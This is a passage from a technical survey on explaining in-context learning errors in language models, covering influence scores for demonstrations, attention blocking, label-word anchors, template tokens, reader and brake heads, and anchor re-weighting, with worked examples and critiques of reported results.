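Here g is the gradient of one example's loss, which shows how that example would change the weights, and H measures how strongly the demonstrations together constrain the weights. If the demonstration and the test item would change the weights in the same direction, the influence is positive and the demonstration helps.

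Suppose, as a small example, that each state is a single number m, which is 1 for a review that looks good and −1 for one that looks bad, and that the labels are also coded as 1 and −1. The four demonstrations have m = 1, −1, 1, 1 and labels 1, −1, 1, −1, so the last is a good review with the wrong label. With λ = 1, H is 5 and β is 2/5 = 0.4. The regression's predictions are off by 0.6 for the first three labels and by 1.4 for the fourth. If we leave the λβ term out of g, each of the first three demonstrations has an influence of 0.6 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.072 on a good test review. The fourth has an influence of −0.6 × 1.4 / 5 = −0.168, so it is the harmful one.

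Self-influence uses the demonstration itself in place of the test item. It is 0.072 for each of the first three demonstrations and 1.4² / 5 = 0.392 for the fourth. A high value means a demonstration's label fits badly with the others. Because self-influence needs no test item, it is convenient for cleaning a set of demonstrations, but it cannot show that a demonstration caused a particular error.

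To test self-influence, *DETAIL* took 100 prompts of 20 demonstrations each and gave four demonstrations in every prompt a wrong label. With Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B, ranking by self-influence found the wrong labels much faster than checking at random, while leave-one-out took about ten times as long and did little better than random. However, leave-one-out measures the effect on one test item, and a wrong label may have little effect on that item. The test therefore doesn't show how well leave-one-out finds the demonstration that changed an answer.

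The other score, influence on the test item, is better suited to diagnosis. On a news task with four topics, Llama-2-13B's accuracy was 26.0% after removing the ten demonstrations with the highest influence, 50.0% after removing ten at random, and 60.0% after removing the ten with the lowest influence. These scores were calculated using the correct answers to the same test items. In a stricter test, *DETAIL* calculated influence on 20 separate items, removed the ten lowest-scoring demonstrations and measured Vicuna-7B's accuracy on new items. Accuracy was 9 to 14 points higher than with random removal on three two-label tasks, but only 3 points higher on the news task. Scoring took 5 to 10 seconds per prompt. Integrated gradients, a token-level method whose scores *DETAIL* added up over each demonstration, took 458 to 1,208 seconds and did about as well as random removal.

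All these experiments used meaningless letters from A to E as labels, so that the models had to learn the task from the demonstrations. With labels such as "positive", a model can also use what it already associates with the word, and the regression does not include those associations. The scores may therefore be less accurate for the film prompt than these results suggest.

### TICDA and tabular models

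*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to tabular foundation models, which are transformers that predict one column of a table from labelled rows, often thousands, in their context. TICDA also fits a ridge regression to the model's states but removes the λβ term from g.

The term matters because the ridge objective contains the penalty only once, for all demonstrations together, whereas DETAIL includes the whole penalty in each demonstration's loss. DETAIL therefore estimates the effect of removing both the demonstration and the penalty, while TICDA estimates the effect of removing the demonstration alone, which corresponds to leave-one-out on the regression. In the four-review example, including λβ changes the numbers but not the ranking, though with more dimensions it can change the ranking too.

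Benihaddadene and colleagues tested both methods on 38 datasets with up to 4,096 demonstrations, 20% of them mislabelled. They used rank correlation to compare the scores with true leave-one-out, and AUC to measure how well each method found the wrong labels. AUC is the chance that a mislabelled demonstration ranks above a correctly labelled one.

| | TabDPT: correlation | TabDPT: AUC | TabICL: correlation | TabICL: AUC |
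|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETAIL | −0.06 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.37 |
| TICDA | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The comparison that makes DETAIL's scores look useless may be unfair. Benihaddadene and colleagues set λ to 10, while *DETAIL* used one billionth for finding wrong labels, and the disputed term grows with λ. TICDA's figure of 0.67 for TabICL is for self-influence. Influence on test items, which is the relevant score for explaining a particular error, had a correlation of only 0.33 with leave-one-out.

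TICDA's advantages may not hold for short prompts. The method assumes that removing one demonstration leaves the states for the others unchanged. In TabICL, those states changed by about 0.5% with 4,096 demonstrations and by about 3% with 512. Nobody measured the change with four, but it is probably much larger.

A second problem is that the influence score is a linear approximation. Benihaddadene and colleagues derive how far it is from the exact effect of removing a demonstration on the regression's loss for that same demonstration:

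```
exact effect = self-influence × (1 − h/2) / (1 − h)²
```

Here h is the leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a demonstration's own label affects the regression's prediction for that demonstration. The exact effect is 1.08 times the score at h = 0.05 and 55 times the score at h = 0.9. Leverage is low when there are many more demonstrations than dimensions, as in large tables, and can approach 1 when there are fewer demonstrations than dimensions, as in most language-model prompts. The exact formula needs no further fitting, so there is little reason to use the approximation in a short prompt.

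### Does a language model behave like the regression?

Even an exact calculation only describes the regression. It explains the language model's error only if the model responds to its demonstrations in a similar way.

The theoretical case for this starts with models trained specifically on regression problems. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises, such transformers can imitate ridge regression and gradient descent, the usual method for fitting weights step by step. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the comparison to language models. If one leaves out the softmax, the effect of the demonstrations on a query q has the same form as a change to a weight matrix W:

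```
W q + Σ_i v_i (k_i · q) = (W + Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q
```

A gradient descent step on a linear layer also adds a sum of such products, with errors in place of the values v and inputs in place of the keys k. Dai and colleagues found that on real tasks, in-context learning behaved similarly to finetuning, which does change the weights.

But an equation of the same form does not show that the model's values act as errors, and real models do use the softmax. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objected that earlier experiments trained models directly for in-context learning, and that the theory's hand-built weights do not resemble those of real language models. It also found that demonstrations and gradient descent changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities in different ways. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) describes the question as still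 under debate.

Influence scores can be useful without settling this debate, as long as the regression predicts what happens when a demonstration is removed. Success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence of that, because any reasonable classifier could detect a label that doesn't fit the others. For example, *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of calculating influence to choose demonstrations from a mixture of tasks, one using a small separate model, RoBERTa, and the other using the language model's own gradients. RoBERTa gave better results, although it has no access to how the language model uses its prompt.

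*DETAIL* found that calculating the scores from a separate text-embedding model, instead of Vicuna-7B's own states, eliminated most of the advantage over removing demonstrations at random on two tasks and about half on a third, but made almost no difference on the news task. The drops on the first three tasks suggest that Vicuna-7B's states contain something specific to how it uses the demonstrations, though the embedding model may simply represent the texts less well.

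One can check influence scores on the prompt at hand. If the regression predicts "positive" for the fifth review when the model writes "negative", it does not reproduce the error, and its scores are a poor guide to the cause. If it also predicts "negative", one can remove or replace the demonstrations with the most negative influence and see whether the model's answer changes. With only four demonstrations, running leave-one-out on all of them is simpler.

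### Correct demonstrations that cause errors

As Qiu and colleagues showed with their edited film reviews, a harmful demonstration need not be mislabelled, so checking the labels is not enough. Their main text gives 96.4% as Llama-2-7B's accuracy with ordinary reviews, but their full results list that as its accuracy without demonstrations, and give 100.0% with ordinary reviews. Accuracy then fell as they edited more of the 32 demonstrations:

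| Edited reviews | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B accuracy | 100.0% | 98.5% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% |

Performance fell by 1.5 points over the first eight edits and by 23.4 over the last eight. When harm builds up like this, leave-one-out may give every demonstration a small score, and the error may not come from any single demonstration.

Qiu and colleagues also altered demonstrations without changing their answers. In logic problems, they added distracting facts and shuffled the premises of all eight demonstrations. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 74.5% to 67.6%. In math problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the marbles' weight in a question about how many there were. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on complex problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions did about as well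 as before.

Whether a demonstration is harmful also depends on the test item. When the film reviews to be classified were edited in the same way, Llama-2-7B scored 93.6% with no demonstrations, 88.7% with edited ones and 48.0% with ordinary ones, so the ordinary demonstrations did more harm. But matching the demonstrations to the test items did not help the two smallest models, Gemma-4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B, which did even worse on edited reviews when the demonstrations were edited too.

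The harmful reviews would be difficult to find by comparing texts, because the embeddings of the original and edited reviews had an average similarity of 0.919, where 1 means identical direction. When Qiu and colleagues made the edited reviews less similar in form to the originals, a small number of them did less harm. The researchers suggest that a misleading demonstration is harder for a model to discount when it closely resembles the ordinary ones.

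The effect of position varied between models. With 28 of the 32 reviews edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last, next to the test item, and 72.9% when they were in random positions. Qiu and colleagues take this to mean that smaller models are especially sensitive to recent demonstrations. But Llama-3.1-8B did worst when the edited reviews came first (85.2%) and best when they came last (92.8%), so it isn't always right to check the last demonstration first.

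Qiu and colleagues also plotted attention in prompts where only the first four reviews were unedited. Both a smaller and a larger model attended strongly to the recent, edited reviews, but the larger model gave more attention to the four unedited ones than the smaller model did. This could explain why larger models were more robust, but they did not test it by blocking attention links.

One can test a suspected demonstration whose label is correct by replacing it with another correct example that has the same label, in the same position. Restoring the original version of an edited film review is a less precise test because it changes both the text and the label. If the answer changes, one cannot tell from the score for the whole demonstration how much of the effect came from changing "can't" to "can" and how much from changing "negative" to "positive".

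## Tracing which prompt tokens feed the answer

Scoring whole demonstrations may show that "Review: I wanted my money back. Answer: negative" led to the model's error, but not whether the model relied on "money back", "negative" or some other token in the line. Finding that out requires following information from token to token by looking at attention links.

A model has too many links between prompt positions to test one by one. Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model, has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads. A 50-token prompt has 1,225 pairs of an earlier and a later position, and each head can link each pair, which makes about 1.4 million links. In practice, researchers find likely links with a measure that takes little compute, then test them with an intervention.

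### Attention weights, saliency scores and attention blocking

The attention weight is the measure that requires the least extra computation, because the model already computes it. It shows how heavily a head reads from a position, but not what the head takes from it. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.6, and that token's value vector would raise the separation by 0.1 at a weight of 1. The token then contributes 0.06. Another token with a weight of only 0.1, whose value vector would raise the separation by 3 at a weight of 1, contributes 0.3, five times as much.

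Weights can mislead in other ways too. Because a head's weights must add up to one, a head with nothing useful to read still attends somewhere, often to the first token of the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a head in Qwen3-4B that gave the first token 0.91 of its attention when no label word appeared twice. The paper also finds that a head's total attention to the relevant label words stays roughly constant as their number grows. One head's total was 0.18 with six such words and 0.19 with nine, so a demonstration can lose attention just because the prompt contains more like it. Finally, each weight applies to a position, and by the later layers the state at the position of "negative" also contains information about the review before it. A high weight there could reflect the word or the review.

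A saliency score combines the attention weight with an estimate of its effect. Wang and colleagues compute it for each pair of positions in layer l as

```
saliency(i, j) = | Σ_h A_h(i, j) · ∂L/∂A_h(i, j) |
```

Here A_h(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j in head h, and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The gradient ∂L/∂A shows how quickly the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight dropped to zero. A link with weight 0.6 and gradient 0.05 scores 0.03, while one with weight 0.1 and gradient 0.9 scores 0.09.

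The absolute value hides whether a link helps or harms. Keeping the sign is better for diagnosis, because a positive product means that removing the link should lower the loss, so the link contributes to the error. Summing over heads can also hide large effects that cancel, although Wang and colleagues report similar results when they take absolute values before summing.

Computing saliency scores for every link takes only one forward and one backward pass. However, a gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it may not predict the effect of removing a link entirely. The scores also depend on the model's confidence. If only two labels matter and the right one has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the separation has size 1 − p. This is 0.7 at p = 0.3 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the same link can look 700 times as important in a wrong answer as in a confident right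 one. Computing the scores from the separation instead of the loss removes this factor.

Attention blocking tests a link directly by setting the attention weights from a position to the chosen tokens to zero, rerunning the model and measuring the change in the answer. If a head's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, setting the first to zero after the softmax leaves the other two at 0.3 and 0.2, while excluding that token before the softmax raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens helps separate the effect of losing particular tokens from the effect of disturbing the model.

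Blocking can also miss the words that caused an error. If the label word "negative" has already collected information from "money back", cutting the answer position off from "money back" removes only the direct route, so the answer may not change.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

Attention weights have been controversial as explanations since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019. They trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, with a single attention layer on tasks such as text classification. The attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. They could also shuffle the weights, or construct very different ones, often with little effect on the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be said to explain it.

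Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that an explanation need not be the only possible one, and that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each input, without showing that a trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. When they imposed those weights on a simpler classifier, it did worse than with the original weights, which suggests that the originals contained information about the task.

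Part of this disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Diagnosing an error requires knowing what the model would have answered without a given link, which an attention weight does not show. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested how well weights identify the inputs that matter by removing inputs to the attention layer in order of weight until the prediction changed. Rankings that used gradients usually changed the prediction after fewer removals, which supports using saliency scores rather than raw weights to choose what to block.

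These experiments used one attention layer, so their numbers do not carry over to a transformer with a thousand heads, but the reason for preferring an intervention still applies. Suppose a head gives "negative" a weight of 0.5 in the film prompt and the separation is −0.4. If blocking that link moves the separation only to −0.38, the large weight hardly mattered. If blocking it moves the separation to +0.6, and blocking random tokens has little effect, the link helped cause the error.

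### Label words as anchors

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang and colleagues combined saliency scores with attention blocking to trace in-context learning in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used four datasets, which covered film reviews, question types, news topics and emotions in dialogue. Most prompts contained one demonstration per class.

To find where information went in GPT2-XL, Wang and colleagues averaged the saliency scores over three groups of links in each layer:

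| Measure | Links it averages over |
|---|---|
| Text to label words | from each label word to all the tokens before it |
| Label words to answer position | from the answer position to each label word |
| All other links | every remaining pair of an earlier and a later token |

In the early layers, the average was high for links from text to label words and low for links from label words to the answer position. In the later layers, links from label words to the answer position had the highest average. This pattern led Wang and colleagues to the anchor hypothesis described earlier, that information collects at the label words in the early layers and moves from there to the answer position in later layers.

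The averages show how important a typical link in each group is, but not how much of the total effect passes through that group. A film-review prompt had about 37 tokens and therefore about 666 links, only two of which ran from a label word to the answer position. Even if each of those two were ten times as salient as the average other link, together they would make up only about 3% of the total saliency.

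The blocking experiment described earlier tested the first half of the hypothesis. Isolating the label words mattered in the first five layers but hardly in the last five. Wang and colleagues measured how often the model still chose the same label and how much its five most likely next words changed. LLaMA-33B gave similar results when they replaced the sentiment labels with "A" and "B", so the finding does not depend on the labels having a relevant meaning.

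For the second half, they added up the attention from the answer position to each label word over all heads in a layer and measured how well it predicted the label the model chose, correct or not. In the later layers, the AUC was close to 0.8, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. This is a correlation, so attention to "negative" could rise together with the answer "negative" without causing it.

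Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a compression experiment. They removed the demonstrations and kept only the stored internal states at their label words and template tokens. GPT-J then gave the same label as with the full prompt for 89% of test items, and GPT2-XL for 79%. When they kept the states at randomly chosen words instead of the label words, agreement fell to 49% in both models. The states at label words therefore contain much of the information the model uses. When the template-token states were left out, however, the model ranked common words such as "the" above all of the labels.

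The main weakness of this evidence is that the models were poor at the tasks. GPT2-XL averaged 51.9% accuracy over the four datasets. It scored 61.3% on film reviews, where guessing gives about 50%, and 15.4% on emotions, where there are four classes. The experiments show what changes these models' answers, which may differ from what lets a better model answer correctly. Wang and colleagues also used the link between attention and predictions to re-weight the label words and to predict which labels a model would confuse.

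### Template tokens and punctuation

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, argued that tokens other than label words also matter. They divided the rest of each demonstration into template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:", stopwords (punctuation and words such as "the" and "of") and content words. After the model processed the full prompt, they blocked attention from the whole test item to one type of token and measured accuracy.

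With four demonstrations, average accuracy over six datasets was as follows:

| Model | Nothing blocked | Content words blocked | Stopwords blocked | Template tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 37.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | 72.3% | 70.7% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 57.4% |

The experiment blocked only the direct route from content words to the test item, so these words may not be as irrelevant as they seem here. In a preprint with the same title, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared this with deleting the content words from the prompt, which also keeps their information from reaching other tokens. Llama 7B averaged 72.8% with content words blocked and 54.9% with them deleted. In three other models, the gap ranged from 5.5 to 12.8 points. Part of the gap may arise because deletion leaves strange text, but the result fits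 an indirect route from content words through template tokens, stopwords and label words to the answer.

Without template tokens, Llama 2 13B's accuracy on news topics fell from 82.8% to 0.5%, while its accuracy on question types barely changed, from 62.8% to 61.4%. Guessing among the four news topics would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped naming topics at all. A large fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the model lost the answer format, not necessarily that it lost information about which label fits the test item.

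Line breaks further complicate the comparison because Bai and colleagues counted them as both template tokens and stopwords, and blocked them with either type. Accuracy was much higher when they left line breaks visible, so the size of the effect depends heavily on this one token. In their preprint's main results, Llama 7B scores 20.8% on news topics with template tokens blocked. A rerun with ten times as many test items gives 64.3%, although they write that the results changed by less than 1%. The rerun may have left the line breaks visible.

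To find out why template tokens matter, Bai and colleagues replaced them with random strings. Llama 33B's average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.2% when every demonstration used the same strings, and to 64.2% when the strings differed between demonstrations. Llama 7B's accuracy fell much further with repeated strings, from 74.8% to 15.5%. The template's wording and its repetition both matter, but how much they matter varies by model.

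### From the text to the label word to the answer

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) describes the route from demonstrations to the answer in three steps. The model first encodes the meaning of each input in the state at the token just before the label. It then merges this encoding with the state at the label word. Finally, it copies label information to the answer position from merged states that resemble its encoding of the test item. Disabling these steps seriously lowered accuracy, though Cho and colleagues also found other routes that work in parallel.

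In the film prompt, the model would collect the meaning of "I wanted my money back" at the colon after the fourth "Answer", then combine it with the label at "negative". If the model encodes the test item, "Slow to start, but I loved the ending", as a bad review, it would retrieve "negative" in the last step. The error would then come from the encoding of the test item rather than from the fourth demonstration.

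Gao and Gao identified the attention heads that carry out a process of this kind in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. All three were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Each prompt contained up to twelve short labelled sentences. Most of the labels were meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn what they meant from the demonstrations. In the results below, a positive separation favours the right answer.

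Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. They used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into the other, to find which states carried the difference. When they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, Qwen's separation fell by 7.18. Value vectors at the label words in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of that change.

They then kept the labels fixed and replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other class. The separation fell by 2.87, and key vectors over the label words in the same layers accounted for 2.35 of that drop. A replacement from the same class had almost no effect (+0.08). The state over a label word therefore gives a head the label through its value vector and the class of the preceding sentence through its key vector.

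In Gao and Gao's experiments, copying both keys and values over the label words at every layer perfectly reproduced the effect of exchanging the labels, but they prove that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at the label words, so once those keys and values are copied, every other position computes exactly what it would in the exchanged prompt. We can learn about the model only from copies restricted to certain layers, or to keys or values alone.

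#### Heads that write and heads that read

In Qwen, about twenty "writer" heads in layers 10 to 23 carry the class of each sentence to its label word. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the test item with the keys at the label words, and copy the labels that match. Removing twenty readers lowered the separation by 0.74, from its usual value of about 0.7 to roughly zero, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02.

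No single reader was essential. The largest drop from removing any one head was 0.14, and that head was one of two that encode the test item's class. Gao and Gao calculate that a separation of 1.3 needs at least seven heads, because none adds more than 0.2 directly. Testing heads one at a time can make every part of a strong effect look negligible, as leave-one-out does when demonstrations are redundant.

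Gao and Gao found 24 "brake" heads in Qwen that work in the opposite direction, lowering the score of the most recent label. Removing them raised the separation by 1.39, almost tripling it, and made the model favour whichever label came last. Removing random heads raised the separation by only 0.22. The readers pay more attention to later label words, and the brakes offset this, so recency bias could come from readers that are too strong or brakes that are too weak. In Llama, removing any single head changed the separation by at most 0.12, but removing its 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90.

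Repeated labels partly determine whether the readers act at all. With one demonstration per class, the model gave the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 96% with six. Heads in Qwen's early layers detect that a label has appeared before, and this signal shifts the readers' attention from the first token to the label words. Adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels raised the separation in all three models. Removing the heads that detect repetition weakened the signal in all three, but Gao and Gao claim a clear effect on the answers only for Qwen.

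The readers' role also varied between models. Gao and Gao changed a prompt so that the other label became correct, then copied only the outputs of twenty readers from the changed run into the original run. With rare words as labels, copying these outputs reproduced 60% of the effect of changing the prompt in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and 45% in Llama.

#### Are these heads enough?

Gao and Gao also tested the heads they had identified by replacing every other head's output at the answer position with either its average output or its output on another prompt. A first set of 79 heads in Qwen kept about 60% of the separation. After a further search, a set of 189 heads more than doubled it. The final set is enough to choose the right label when the states over the demonstrations are normal, but it does not reproduce the full model. Someone diagnosing errors should be wary of a reduced model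 that outperforms the original, because it may leave out the parts that cause the errors.

The choice of replacement values also matters. When Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text, their chosen heads did no better than random ones, probably because replacing about a thousand outputs with unsuitable values put the later layers in states that don't normally occur. Blocking attention carries the same risk when it removes many links at once.

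#### When label words have a meaning of their own

Labels such as "positive" can affect the answer without any help from the demonstrations. To measure this, Gao and Gao ran each prompt twice, once with suitable label words and once with those words exchanged. In both runs, they counted the label that the demonstrations called for as right:

```
effect of demonstrations = (normal + exchanged) / 2
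effect of word meaning   = (normal − exchanged) / 2
```

Qwen's separation was 5.40 with normal labels and 0.35 with exchanged labels. The demonstrations therefore contributed about 2.9 and the meaning of the words about 2.5. When the labels are exchanged, the two effects almost cancel. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered at close to chance with flipped labels in Krishna Kumar's experiment.

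The effect of word meaning mostly bypasses the heads that read from label words. Removing most of Qwen's feed-forward layers lowered the separation by 3.8 with meaningful labels and by only 1.1 with meaningless symbols. A trace of attention to the demonstrations can therefore miss almost half of what determines an answer such as "negative". The two runs with normal and exchanged labels measure the missed part and require only the model's label scores.

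Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and the repetition signal in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The demonstrations outweighed word meaning by a wider margin in the larger models. The 189 heads also kept 79% of the demonstrations' effect in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. These results all come from short sentences with two labels, so it is uncertain whether longer answers or tasks with many labels depend on the same heads.

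### How far the accounts conflict

All four accounts agree that the answer position gets little directly from the content words of the demonstrations. Other tokens collect that information first. The main disagreement is about which tokens these are, and much of it comes from what each experiment left visible:

| Account | What the experiment changed | What stayed in place | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
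| Wang and colleagues | links from label words to all earlier tokens, in some layers | links from the answer position | whether the output changed |
| Bai and colleagues | links from the test item to one type of token | links to label words and instructions | accuracy |
| Gao and Gao | keys or values over label words | all attention links | separation |

Bai and colleagues never blocked the label words in their main experiments, so those results cannot show that template tokens matter more than label words. When they did block them, Llama 7B's accuracy with only template tokens visible fell from 66.3% to 40.7% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and colleagues could not compress the demonstrations without keeping the template tokens. Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that template tokens mainly lead the model to answer with a label, and label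 words help it choose which one.

That division is not strict. Llama 33B still scored 71.8% on the same task when the demonstrations' label words were blocked, compared with 79.0% when they were visible and 58.1% without demonstrations. Template tokens that come after a label word can attend to it, so they can probably pass the label on. The anchor hypothesis is too narrow if it means that label words are the only route from the demonstrations to the answer.

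Differences in method do not fully explain a second conflict, over when label words collect their information. Wang and colleagues found the largest effect in the first five layers, whereas Gao and Gao found almost none in the first seven layers of Llama-3.2-3B. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues cut label words off from everything before them, including the template. In one of their examples, cutting them off in the early layers damaged the answer format without changing the preferred label. The model still ranked "World" above the other labels, but its most likely next words became a line break, "The" and "Google". Gao and Gao changed only the class of a sentence, so their test would not detect such damage. The models also differ, and nobody has run both tests on the same one.

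For the fourth demonstration in the film prompt, the safest first step is therefore to block the answer position's links to the whole line, including the line break after "negative". If the answer changes to "positive", restoring the links to the label word, the template tokens and the review text separately can show which brings the error back. Blocking only the links from "negative" to the review, with the answer position's links intact, tests whether "money back" acted through the label word. That block should cover the early and middle layers and leave the label word's links to the template intact.

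## Explaining label errors from attention to the label words

Attention blocking can show that the model took "negative" from the fourth demonstration, but not why it preferred that label word to the others. Wang and colleagues found that GPT2-XL and GPT-J tended to answer with the label word that got more attention from the answer position in the later layers. If answers follow attention, the cause of a label error should be visible in the query vector at the answer position and the key vectors at the label words, which together determine that attention.

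For a single head, comparing two label words takes one line, because the softmax divides both weights by the same total, which cancels:

```
log [ weight(i) / weight(j) ] = q · (k_i − k_j) / √d
```

In the notation of the attention formula given earlier, q is the query at the answer position, and k_i and k_j are the keys at the two label words. Only q changes with the test item. If the two keys are identical, the head gives both words equal attention for every test item and cannot help the model choose between them.

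### Predicting which labels a model confuses

Wang and colleagues used this idea to predict which labels GPT2-XL would mix up. Their method has five steps:

1. Keep the demonstrations fixed, run the model on many test items, and record each head's query vector at the answer position.
2. Subtract the mean query vector, then find the ten directions, all at right angles, along which the remainder varies most. Call them v_1 to v_10, and their standard deviations σ_1 to σ_10.
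3. Project each label word's key onto these directions and scale the results, so that the m-th number is σ_m (v_m · k). Join the numbers from all heads into one list per label word.
4. Measure the distance between the lists for each pair of labels, and divide by the largest distance. A small result predicts a lot of confusion.
5. For comparison, measure the real confusion. For each pair of labels, take the test items that truly belong to one of the two and calculate the AUC of the model's probabilities. The closer the AUC is to 0.5, the more the model confuses the two.

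With the scaling in step 3, the squared distance for one head equals the variance of q · (k_i − k_j) across test items, if all directions are kept. So two labels are far apart if attention shifts strongly between them from one test item to the next.

Subtracting the mean in step 2 keeps label bias out of the result. If two keys differ only along the mean query vector, one label gets extra attention for every test item, which is bias rather than confusion. Bias doesn't affect the AUC in step 5 either, because adding the same amount to every separation doesn't change how the items rank.

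Suppose the film prompt has a third label, "mixed", we keep only two directions, and the projected keys are (0, 0) for "negative", (1, 0) for "mixed" and (4, 3) for "positive".

| Pair | Distance | Divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|
| negative and mixed | 1 | 0.2 |
| mixed and positive | √18 ≈ 4.24 | 0.85 |
| negative and positive | 5 | 1 |

The method predicts that the model will mostly confuse "negative" with "mixed", but it only ranks the pairs. The furthest pair always gets 1, even if the model confuses all three labels badly. The original film prompt has two labels, so its only pair would get 1 whatever the keys were. In that case one would have to compare the distance before division with the distance in a similar prompt that works.

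Wang and colleagues tested the method on 500 questions from TREC, a dataset that sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for. The method correctly identified "Description" and "Entity" as the pair that GPT2-XL confused most. It also did reasonably well on the pairs that combine "Abbreviation" with either of these two. Using anywhere from 5 to 200 directions instead of ten gave similar results.

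This evidence is thin because it comes from one old model, GPT2-XL, and one dataset, TREC, with one demonstration per class. Wang and colleagues chose TREC because the model confused some of its categories much more than others. They compared two heat maps by eye and called the correlation high without giving a coefficient. They also don't say which layer the vectors came from, which anyone repeating the test would need to know.

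They did not test whether changing the keys changes the confusion. "Description" and "Entity" questions may simply be hard to tell apart, and the similar keys could result from that difficulty rather than cause the confusion. A useful control would check whether the similarity of the demonstrations' texts predicts the confusion as well as the similarity of the keys does.

The distance also measures how much attention varies, but not whether it varies in the right way. A head that shifts its attention between two label words according to the length of the question would increase the distance between their keys without helping the model choose between them. Joining the numbers from all heads makes this worse, because a head with almost no effect on the answer counts as much as one with a large effect.

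#### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the key-distance test on a newer model. The closest evidence is from Gao and Gao, whose patching experiments showed that keys over the label words carry the class of the preceding sentence. They also tested tasks that their models could not learn from demonstrations, such as sorting words by their third letter. Adding the missing class signal by hand to both the keys and the queries raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, but adding it to only one of them did almost nothing. So errors can occur because the keys lack class information, but keys that carry it are not enough if the query vector has nothing to match against them.

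Gao and Gao found that repeated labels help activate the heads that read label words. This matters for applying the test today because Wang and colleagues used only one demonstration per class. Gao and Gao also found that the effect varies by model. When no label repeated, Qwen3-4B still answered with one of the labels on 10% of prompts and Llama-3.2-3B on 67%.

The second finding concerns how the model represents the test item's class. In Qwen3-4B, two heads accounted for 40% of the effect of switching the test item to the other class. They write in a direction almost unrelated to the one that marks the class at the label words (a cosine of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction). Directly comparing the internal states at the answer position and a label word could therefore miss a match between them. One has to compare them through the head's query and key vectors, as Wang and colleagues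 did.

Attention to label words may also fail to explain some errors. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* found that the heads that help a model recognise the task attend broadly to the demonstrations' labels, while the heads that help it choose the right label attend mostly to the test item. Simple label copying also does not explain how the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt found most important for few-shot accuracy work, although many of them were induction heads earlier in training.

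#### Using the vectors on a single error

For a given prompt, key distances are the same for every test item, so they cannot explain why the model mislabeled the fifth review but labeled another positive review correctly. To investigate that difference, one can calculate q · (k_positive − k_negative) / √d in the heads that matter, first for several positive reviews that the model labels correctly and then for the fifth. If the correctly labeled reviews give values around 1 and the fifth gives −0.3, the keys are different enough to separate the labels, and the problem is in the query vector, that is, in how the model encoded "Slow to start, but I loved the ending". If positive and negative reviews both give values near zero, the keys are too similar or the query vectors carry too little information about the class.

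### Re-weighting the label words

If the formula explains errors, changing the attention weights should correct some of them. Wang and colleagues noticed that the formula looks like logistic regression with no intercept, the constant that makes one class more likely across the board. They added one by multiplying the attention to each label word by exp(β):

```
log [ new weight(i) / new weight(j) ] = β_i − β_j + q · (k_i − k_j) / √d
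```

If a head gives "positive" a weight of 0.3 and "negative" 0.1, then β = 0 for "positive" and β = 1.1 for "negative" makes the two equal. Every label has its own β in every head, and gradient descent sets the values. Wang and colleagues call the method anchor re-weighting. GPT2-XL's accuracy rose on all four datasets:

| | Film reviews | Question types (TREC) | News topics | Emotions | Average |
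|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.3% | 57.6% | 73.3% | 15.4% | 51.9% |
| Re-weighted | 90.1% | 60.9% | 81.9% | 41.6% | 68.6% |

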